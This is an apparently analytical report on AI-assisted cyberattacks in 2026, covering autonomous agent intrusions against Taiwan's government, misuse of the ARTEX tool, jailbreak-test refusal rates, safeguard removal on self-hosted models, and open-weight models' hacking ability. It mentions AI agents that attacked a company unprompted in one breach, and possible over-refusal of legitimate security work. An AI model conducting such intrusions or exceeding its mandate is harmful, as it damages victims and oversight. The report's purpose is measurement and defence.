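The closest thing to a confirmed case is a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described it as the first such exploit Google had identified. It targeted a popular tool for administering computer systems. Several criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once, but Google found it and alerted the tool's maintainers, who issued a patch.

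Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help them both find and exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), the evidence was in the code, which had overly explanatory comments, a made-up severity rating for the flaw and a style common in AI-written programs. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, so it was judging from the code rather than from a record of their requests.

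These signs are good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have discovered the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which models are good at finding and conventional scanning tools tend to miss. But human researchers find such mistakes too.

The exploit also has no confirmed victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group said only that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use", and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered too. The exploit also required valid login details. The case shows only that criminals probably had an AI-built zero-day exploit and meant to use it. In the Hugging Face breach, AI agents did use zero-days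 against a real company, but nobody had told them to attack it.

State-backed groups have shown interest in the same kind of research. Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse publicly known flaws and check exploits for them. This would give the group a larger stock of N-day exploits. Google also saw groups linked to China using models to look for new flaws, particularly in devices such as routers. Still, malicious users most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

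### Agents in the summer of 2026

In August, the Israeli security company Dream published research on a campaign against the government of Taiwan. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes Dream as saying the attackers' system could "adapt mid-operation without human intervention". The system's AI agents ran on openly available models, looked up methods suited to their targets and corrected their own mistakes.

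SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that, in 12 waves over about four days in early July, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

News reports differ on how far the campaign spread. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, wrote that it had "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents expanded the operation to these organisations and scanned them for weaknesses, which doesn't necessarily mean they got in.

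The attack was also less autonomous than some headlines suggested. Dream called it "near-autonomous" and stressed how much careful work had gone into building the system, coordinating the agents and adjusting them to the task. People seem to have done most of their work before the attack began. A group without the skill to build such a system could not have carried out the attack, even if running it took little human effort.

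Dream learned all this from an archive of nearly 1,400 files that the attackers had left online. The files are unusually direct evidence of what the agents did, but they don't establish who the attackers were. CyberScoop describes them as suspected Chinese hackers, while SecureWorld notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed their origin.

Two smaller cases came to light in the same month, also because attackers had left files exposed. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agent scanned 460 targets and breached three organisations. That the operator got this far despite leaving files exposed suggests that attackers don't need to be especially careful.

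The other case was an espionage campaign linked to China. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hunt found the attackers' logs alongside victims' source code. The attackers had built Claude Code and a DeepSeek model into the operation instead of using them only for research. Researchers are more likely to find this kind of evidence when attackers are careless, so more careful attackers may be missing from the record.

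### The autumn rise

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers were misusing it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. In one campaign, criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, attackers who had compromised a backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The alert does not give the number of successful sign-ins. It reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

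The best-known victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. Martin (2026) reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that the incident had disrupted staff services, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of that disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. It notified the people affected but found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff in general, and it knew of no ransom demand.

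The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated" campaign and confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). An EU official told Politico that the EU's own cybersecurity service had identified ARTEX. The Commission has not said who the attackers were or what they wanted. It has also not explained which steps the AI carried out, so "AI-generated" does not necessarily mean that nobody was directing the campaign. The incident is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks can disrupt a major institution, but it provides very limited evidence of how autonomous such attacks are.

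Five days after the Commission's confirmation, the NCSC announced the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others left the attackers with a foothold, which people or agents could use later.

The weaknesses were not new, and the NCSC thought the agents' security tools would "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", as Martin quoted. But agents changed how attackers could use those weaknesses, because an agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns from each failure at once and costs little to run. It can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected service that might previously have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC attributed the low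 cost largely to cheap open models and to people reselling access to commercial ones.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. It warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and described a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential executive order requires it, so the title is not evidence that attackers have unusually advanced models.

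The size of the rise is hard to judge. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes. America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup gives one indirect measure, a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Nine-tenths of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool in early October. The count shows how quickly the tool spread, but it is not a count of attacks, because some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

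Agencies in Britain, the United States and the EU reported AI-assisted attacks within about two weeks of each other. Their reports are not fully independent, because all three at least partly concern ARTEX, and officials may have looked harder for it after the FBI described it. But extra attention alone would not explain stolen South Korean records or ten days of disruption in Brussels.

### Attacks compared with tests

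The gap between the record and the tests varies a good deal from one part of an intrusion to another.

| Part of an intrusion | In tests | In reported attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all recent models can do it | Agents have surveyed hundreds of targets in a single operation |
| Getting in | The strongest models find zero-days and build exploits for them | Agents mostly use familiar weaknesses, and one criminal group had a zero-day exploit that AI probably helped to build |
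| Moving through a network | The strongest models do this without help in simulated networks | Claude did this in the 2025 espionage campaign, but few of the banned accounts asked for it |
| Reaching the goal | GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy in every run | Attackers have stolen records, and people directed the final step in at least one case |
| Avoiding detection | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about half of its attempts | The NCSC describes the activity as noisy, and several attackers exposed their own files |

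The gap is smallest in reconnaissance, where attackers already use agents for much the same work as in tests. Mistakes also matter least at this stage, because an agent that misjudges one server can move on to the next.

The largest gap is in finding and exploiting new flaws. Anthropic and its partners had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities by May. That month, Google reported a single exploit, which may never have worked. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because attackers, unlike companies, hide what they find. But the NCSC's description of the autumn attacks also suggests a gap.

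The middle and late stages are harder to compare. In August, Booz Allen published tests of 18 American and Chinese models on a network it described as defended. About two-thirds of the models reliably got in without any login details, but only one, Claude Mythos, could reliably complete the whole intrusion. Most of the others stalled before taking full control. This fits the observed attacks, in which agents do a lot of the early work and people often take over later.

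Booz Allen also found that fairly simple supporting software could make up for a model's weaker capabilities. The attack on Taiwan may be a real example, since the attackers used open models with a system they had carefully built around them.

Evasion is the one area where demand clearly exceeds what the tests suggest agents can do. The holders of more than four-fifths of the banned accounts wanted help with it, but it was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests. The requests and the tests don't quite match, because many account holders wanted to disguise a file from antivirus software, which is easier than keeping an agent unnoticed in a network for days. Still, attackers plainly value stealth and would have a reason to adopt a model that was better at it.

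### Were autonomous attacks "largely aspirational"?

CSIS argued in the spring that the public was wrong to focus on autonomous attacks, which remained "largely aspirational". The urgent problem, it wrote, was that AI was making existing methods faster, cheaper and available to more people. It warned that defenders who concentrated on AI-built zero-days risked "preparing for the wrong fight".

The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most of them relied on established methods. AI-written malicious software often contained serious errors that less skilled criminals could not recognise. The espionage that Anthropic reported was among the first cases of its kind, and a state-sponsored group probably carried it out. CSIS considered the Mexican breach more representative because a person directed it throughout.

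CrowdStrike's figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it counts attacks by groups that use AI. It could rise sharply when a few busy groups adopt AI, even if they attack no more often than before.

The claim about methods has held up well. In November the NCSC was still seeing attackers use old weaknesses and ordinary tools, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. CSIS had recommended similar basics, including faster patching and stronger login controls. An organisation that followed CSIS's advice in the spring would have been better prepared for the autumn than one that spent the money on detecting unusual exploits.

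The claim about autonomy was out of date within about three months, when agents were attacking Taiwan's government largely on their own. By late autumn the FBI was describing highly automated attacks as a general trend. CSIS had qualified its claim with "for now", but its readers could easily have expected more time. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had come closer to what happened in June, when it warned of a transformation in cyber capabilities and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted by Martin).

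Part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous". No documented criminal or state campaign has been autonomous in the sense that AI chose the victim and needed no human preparation. ThreatRoundup notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the tools in the attacks the FBI described. But by July, attackers had used an agent to get from first contact to stolen data with little human help. This second kind of autonomy is more useful for defenders to consider, because it determines how many organisations one person can attack at once and how quickly victims have to respond.

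CSIS may also have been wrong about who benefits. It cited CrowdStrike's view that moderately resourced groups would gain the most, since they know enough to check a model's work but lack the staff to operate at scale. But the FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets. The NCSC's statement that the tools add nothing for a typical attacker doesn't rule this out, because a novice starts with fewer abilities. However, the FBI did not identify any novices, and the best-documented operators, in Mexico and Taiwan, were skilled. For now, the evidence that AI helps capable attackers do more is stronger than the evidence that it makes beginners capable.

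## How much attacker use would go unnoticed?

Most attacker use would probably go unnoticed, though nobody can yet reliably estimate the share. Attacker use counts as observed only when somebody detects the attack, recognises that AI played a part and publishes the finding, and cases are lost at each step.

Attackers may be using AI in a certain way even if nobody has seen them do it. How likely that is depends partly on the chance that someone would have noticed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a group is using AI in this way, and a year passes with no report of it. If such use had a 90% chance of being reported in that time, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance of being reported, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

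### Where the evidence comes from

The most detailed evidence is in developers' usage logs. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that these logs show a developer exactly what an attacker asked a model to do. Anthropic used such logs to study 832 banned accounts. But a developer can only study accounts it has noticed, and a dangerous account can look ordinary, as the techniques in the 2025 espionage campaign did. Guru and colleagues add that the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry yet for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, so analysts who see this have no standard label to count it under.

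A developer's logs cover only the models it runs. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with its developer. The campaign against Taiwan's government used openly available models and was discovered through files the attackers had left online. When an attack involves several companies' models, each company's logs show only part of it. Developers also decide what to publish.

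Investigators who arrive after an attack work from evidence on the victim's side, including malicious files and system records. Sometimes this evidence establishes that the attacker used AI, for example when a malicious program contacts a language model while it runs. More often, investigators have to infer AI use from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. The security company ReliaQuest found several signs of AI in the code behind thousands of fake booking pages, but cautioned that none was definitive on its own. Such signs also can't show whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without AI.

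Normally only the victim and any company it hires have this evidence, and many victims never look closely. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 16% of businesses said they used, or would use, an incident-response company approved by the NCSC. Most organisations interviewed for the survey weren't explicitly aware of AI in attacks on them but assumed attackers were using it.

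Criminal forums are easier for outsiders to study. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 175,290 forum threads related to AI, dating from November 2022 to July 2026, and read several thousand of them closely. They found little disruption to the technical side of cybercrime. Forum members used AI mainly for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud. Those who used it for programming mostly wanted help with generic code, and novices benefited little from the tools. Hughes and colleagues argue that if the tools had made a big difference to hacking, a market in adapted tools and services would normally have appeared on the forums.

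This is a good argument about people who buy and sell on open forums, because sellers have to advertise. It is much weaker for closed groups and larger operations, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the data do not cover. The data also end on 10 July 2026, before the first known misuse of ARTEX, so the forum study doesn't contradict the rise in attacks that autumn.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a large forum on the anonymous Tor network. Members often discussed AI in the communities for sharing knowledge, but hardly mentioned it in those devoted to forging identities, defrauding banks or laundering money. Perhaps criminals use AI mainly to learn and prepare, or perhaps people with a working fraud say less about their methods. In either case, the posts disproportionately reflect a small minority, since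 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the content. Sundriyal and colleagues also cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud that the FBI received in 2025, so the lack of discussion in some communities doesn't show that such fraud was absent. However, victims who complain may only be guessing that AI was involved.

Public security tools are the most accessible evidence, because anyone can download one and test what it can do. This gives a minimum for what attackers have available. The security writer Daniel Miessler tracks 154 open-source AI tools for attacking systems, including which ones attackers have used, in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026). Any such list leaves out private tools, and a tool's popularity, as with ARTEX, doesn't show how many attacks have used it.

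### What ten confirmed cases could mean

A rough calculation shows how little a handful of confirmed cases can establish. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. Assume that investigators examine one reported case in five closely enough to recognise AI. Nobody has measured that second share, and the figure here is purely an illustration. On these numbers, 3% of AI-assisted attacks become visible (0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03), and ten confirmed cases would fit about 330 real ones. The general formula is

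real attacks ≈ confirmed cases ÷ (share reported × share examined closely)

The table gives the number of real attacks that would fit ten confirmed cases under other assumptions.

| Share reported | 5% examined closely | 20% examined closely | 50% examined closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,300 | 830 | 330 |
| 15% | 1,300 | 330 | 130 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 40 |

The estimates range from 40 to 3,300, so they depend far more on the assumptions than on the ten confirmed cases. Even if the 3% were exactly right, chance means that ten confirmed cases could easily come from anywhere from 160 to 610 attacks.

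All three reporting shares in the table come from one old survey, which is probably also the source of the 15% figure. *Cybercrime against Businesses, 2005* (Rantala, 2008) found that 15% of American businesses that detected an incident told law enforcement. That is a share of businesses, not of crimes, and only 23% of the businesses invited to take the survey did so. The share was 6% for "cyber attacks", most of which were virus infections, and just over 50% for thefts such as fraud and embezzlement. Half of the businesses that did not report an incident saw nothing to gain from doing so.

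Other estimates of how much cybercrime is reported are also low. *FBI survey finds cybercrime rising* (2006) gives 9% for American organisations attacked in 2005, and *Full Count?* (2020) quotes an FBI estimate that its complaints database captures about 12% of cybercrime. In the latest British survey, 40% of affected businesses told anyone outside the organisation about their most disruptive breach. The survey's more detailed figures imply that at most about 6% told the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting service.

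These figures are low partly because most incidents are minor. Phishing emails dominate the British survey, and 72% of the businesses that did not report their worst breach thought it wasn't significant enough. Victims are probably more likely to report a serious intrusion, so the bottom row of the table may be more accurate for attacks that do real damage.

The example also leaves out attacks that victims never notice. If victims miss half of all attacks, the 330 becomes about 670. But some cases become public without a police report. Some of the best-documented campaigns became known through a developer's logs or attackers' exposed files, which would make the visible share larger than 3%.

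The same arithmetic helps in the harder case, where nobody has seen any attacks. If each attack had an independent 3% chance of becoming visible, the chance that nobody had seen one would be about 50% after 23 attacks and about 5% after 100. The lack of sightings would then be good evidence that there had not been hundreds of attacks of a given kind, but poor evidence that there had not been a dozen.

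The number of reported attacks can also change because attention changes. Miessler's public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 80 reported AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If investigators had gone from closely examining 20% of reported cases to 40%, the count would have doubled with no increase in attacks. Miessler warns that the tracker counts what "got noticed and written up". The kind of case also changed, which is harder to explain by attention alone. AI did at least part of the attack work itself in 13 of the 80 cases in 2025 and in 79 of the 177 in 2026.

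### Why the reports may exaggerate

The errors described so far mostly make attacker use look smaller than it is, but commercial incentives can make it look larger. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and an AI laboratory that reports catching a dangerous attacker advertises both the power of its model and the quality of its monitoring. Hughes and colleagues warn that organisations publishing such reports have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Laboratories also have a reason to stay quiet, since misuse of their products is embarrassing, so their reports could overstate or understate attacker use.

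Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks on Miessler's tracker since 2023. The tracker grades 146 of the 289 as confirmed. In another 110, a credible security company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and in the remaining 33 the evidence was weaker.

Loose definitions cause even larger errors. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, were "AI-driven". Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor, and the other two were at MIT. The paper cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, but *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of them mentioned AI.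 Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists could not tell how the researchers had decided that AI was involved. MIT's business school withdrew the paper that October after experts ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

A year later, CBS News reported a similar number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could cover anything from a criminal polishing an email with a chatbot to an agent carrying out the whole intrusion. We learn almost nothing about the overhang from attacks of the first kind, because the criminal is using a tiny part of what current models can do.

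Careful claims also lose their qualifications as they spread. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* hedged its claims that AI had helped to develop a zero-day exploit the company had found and that the company had prevented an attack. The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* stated both claims as facts, although the article kept the qualification about AI's role.

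If only half of the ten confirmed cases in the worked example had really involved AI, the estimate of 330 would fall to about 170. That is a substantial correction, but much smaller than the range in the table. Not all vendors exaggerate, either. Sophos, which has more than 625,000 customer organisations, reported in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up familiar operations, while evidence of entirely new types of attack was "limited rather than absent". This finding is more credible because Sophos had little to gain from playing down new threats.

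### State operations

The absence of reported AI use is weakest as evidence when the attackers are states. A company hit by extortion finds out when the demand arrives, but a ministry may never learn that a spy has copied its documents, because it still has the originals. If an intelligence service discovers the operation, it may keep quiet so that it can continue watching or protect the way it found out. Forum studies don't help here, and Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded state actors from theirs.

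The publicly known state-linked cases are probably unrepresentative. One group was discovered because it used Claude, whose developer was monitoring for misuse, and others exposed their own files. A state that ran its own models and kept its files secure would not be discovered in either of these ways. Much of the public evidence also comes from American companies, and it shows almost nothing about what Western intelligence agencies do with the same models.

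The lack of a public case in which a state used an AI-found zero-day should therefore change an analyst's estimate of the likelihood of such use very little, and it is no reason to raise that estimate. An analyst who thought the chance was even should still think it is about even, and would need other evidence, such as what the state can obtain and what it wants, to change that estimate much.

### Better measurement

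Decoy systems could replace some of the guesswork. A decoy is a computer that looks like a worthwhile target but is set up only to watch intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its owner can record every attack on it without relying on a victim to notice or report one. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes decoys designed to attract AI agents and draw out information about them, which could show how common such attacks are and what the agents are after. Decoys would be best at measuring attacks by criminals who try many targets, and would reveal little about a spy who wants one ministry's files.

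The essay also calls for research into recognising AI use from the traces an attack leaves, and for an exchange where model developers, cloud companies and others would pool signs of attacks by agents. Pooling helps because each organisation holds different evidence. Google already compares Gemini's logs with evidence from real incidents, but few other organisations have both. If contributions were voluntary, members' incentives would still affect what they shared, so the essay also recommends that governments collect their own evidence.

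Sharing data also requires agreed definitions. The US government's audit office, GAO, examined 12 federal agencies and found that they classified cybercrime differently and had no central system for collecting the data, partly because they lacked an agreed definition. The National Academies' *Report Calls for Creation of National Information Clearinghouse for Cybercrime Data* (2025) proposes a common classification for the FBI to adopt, with later changes to account for AI. It also proposes improving the national household survey of crime victims, which could improve the first number in the worked example because it reaches people who never went to the police.

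The second number, the share of cases that investigators examine closely enough to recognise AI, would be fairly cheap to improve. An agency could pick reported intrusions at random and investigate them thoroughly, whether or not anyone suspected AI. Random selection matters because people who look only for AI tend to find it. When Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out relevant forum threads, the selected threads made AI-assisted coding look far more prominent than it was in their random samples.

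## Who can obtain the strongest capabilities?

Only the developers, some government testers and organisations the developers have vetted can use the strongest models for offensive security work with few or no safeguards. The public can use many of the same models with safeguards on. Anyone can also download open-weight models, which in 2026 were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Restricting access is the first barrier to attackers using the capabilities seen in tests, and so far it has mainly delayed them.

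### Vetting and safeguards

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to 11 launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which is expensive for a small security team.

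Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. Its later releases separated general access from vetted access. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as Anthropic's general model, Fable 5, without the cyber safeguards and available only to vetted organisations. Two customers can therefore use essentially the same model, but only the vetted one can get it to build an exploit.

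On 6 October Anthropic expanded its vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, to three tiers. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and those who qualify get the company's most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. Glasswing members move to a tier called Specialized Access.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive. OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced security work first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Everyone else gets a version with several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers screen users' requests and the model's actions, and the company looks for misuse afterwards and acts against it.

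OpenAI has published one measure of how well the first layer works, the jailbreak tests mentioned earlier. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five. Because the tests consist of deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, the 91.5% figure does not measure the share of ordinary malicious requests that Astra refuses or the share of attackers that OpenAI stops. The other layers may catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

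A model can score well on such a test by refusing too much. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, including for defenders, but its announcement has no matching figure for how often Astra refuses legitimate security work. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from recognising attackers and how much from greater caution with everyone.

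None of these measures can stop an attacker who gets round them or who uses a model outside the developer's control.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most careful public estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they were released. For each, it looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

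AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second was the cyber range, mainly The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. There each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

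| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The published estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the better of the two. In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened.

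GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation on track. It regards the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. Clark suggested in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well than closed ones. He co-founded a company that sells closed models, but Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar view from tests of another open-weight model. Irregular thought the remaining gap had less to do with security knowledge than with staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over a long operation.

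The open-weight models were also much cheaper:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

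For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times. The extra runs would not help much against a network where the model always gets stuck at the same point, but they would help a criminal who wants to try many easy targets. This comparison uses the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ, and an attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy suitable hardware.

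The study probably slightly understates what the open-weight models can do, because AISI did not tune its software to maximise their performance. Safeguards barely affected the results, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

More importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump, which might take them much longer.

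### American tests and Kimi K3

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and agreed with AISI's result on short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber capabilities as equal to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the April models. On ExploitBench it earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

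CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. It ran the model on its own servers, as an attacker could, and noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's tests had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. That figure measures overall capability, not just hacking.

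The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly before Moonshot released the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never managed to run its own code, whereas the most capable models ran theirs for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not block any of these attempts.

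However, the lag depends a good deal on the measure. Kimi K3's average was about the same as Opus 4.6's five months earlier, in February, but one of its ten runs completed the whole attack, only about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

### When did the April capabilities become available to everyone?

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for the April jump, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This estimate can be checked against two releases.

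Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

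*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model to Mythos Preview because both could build complete exploits by themselves. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a Firefox exploit that could take files from a user's computer.

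GLM-5.3 did less well in other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, that is the level of January or February, a little below Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in nine out of ten such scenarios. GLM-5.3 seems able to build the same kinds of exploits as Mythos Preview but weaker at long operations.

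The second release was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot launched it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with patched machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which took the figures from AISI's results. A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better, but the similar results across three ranges are fairly good evidence that the models are close. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*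 (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42.

Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and did modestly better on Anthropic's exploit tests, so an open-weight model that matches it has very probably reached the April level. The forecast was about right, since GLM-5.3 had part of the capability at the start of the window and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which arrived at the end, seems to have all of it. June to November is five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Open-weight developers did not take unusually long to match the April jump, at least on these tests.

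AISI had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. Ordinary customers get Anthropic's models with the safeguards on. An open-weight model may therefore now be the most useful one for breaking into a network if the attacker lacks vetted access, even though closed models score higher in tests.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. Adding the same lag of 4 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. This forecast is less certain than the first one seems in hindsight, because it assumes that a lag measured on a handful of models will hold again. Open-weight models would also have to improve a lot in that time, since neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could finish Zero Energy, the range that Astra solved in every completed run.

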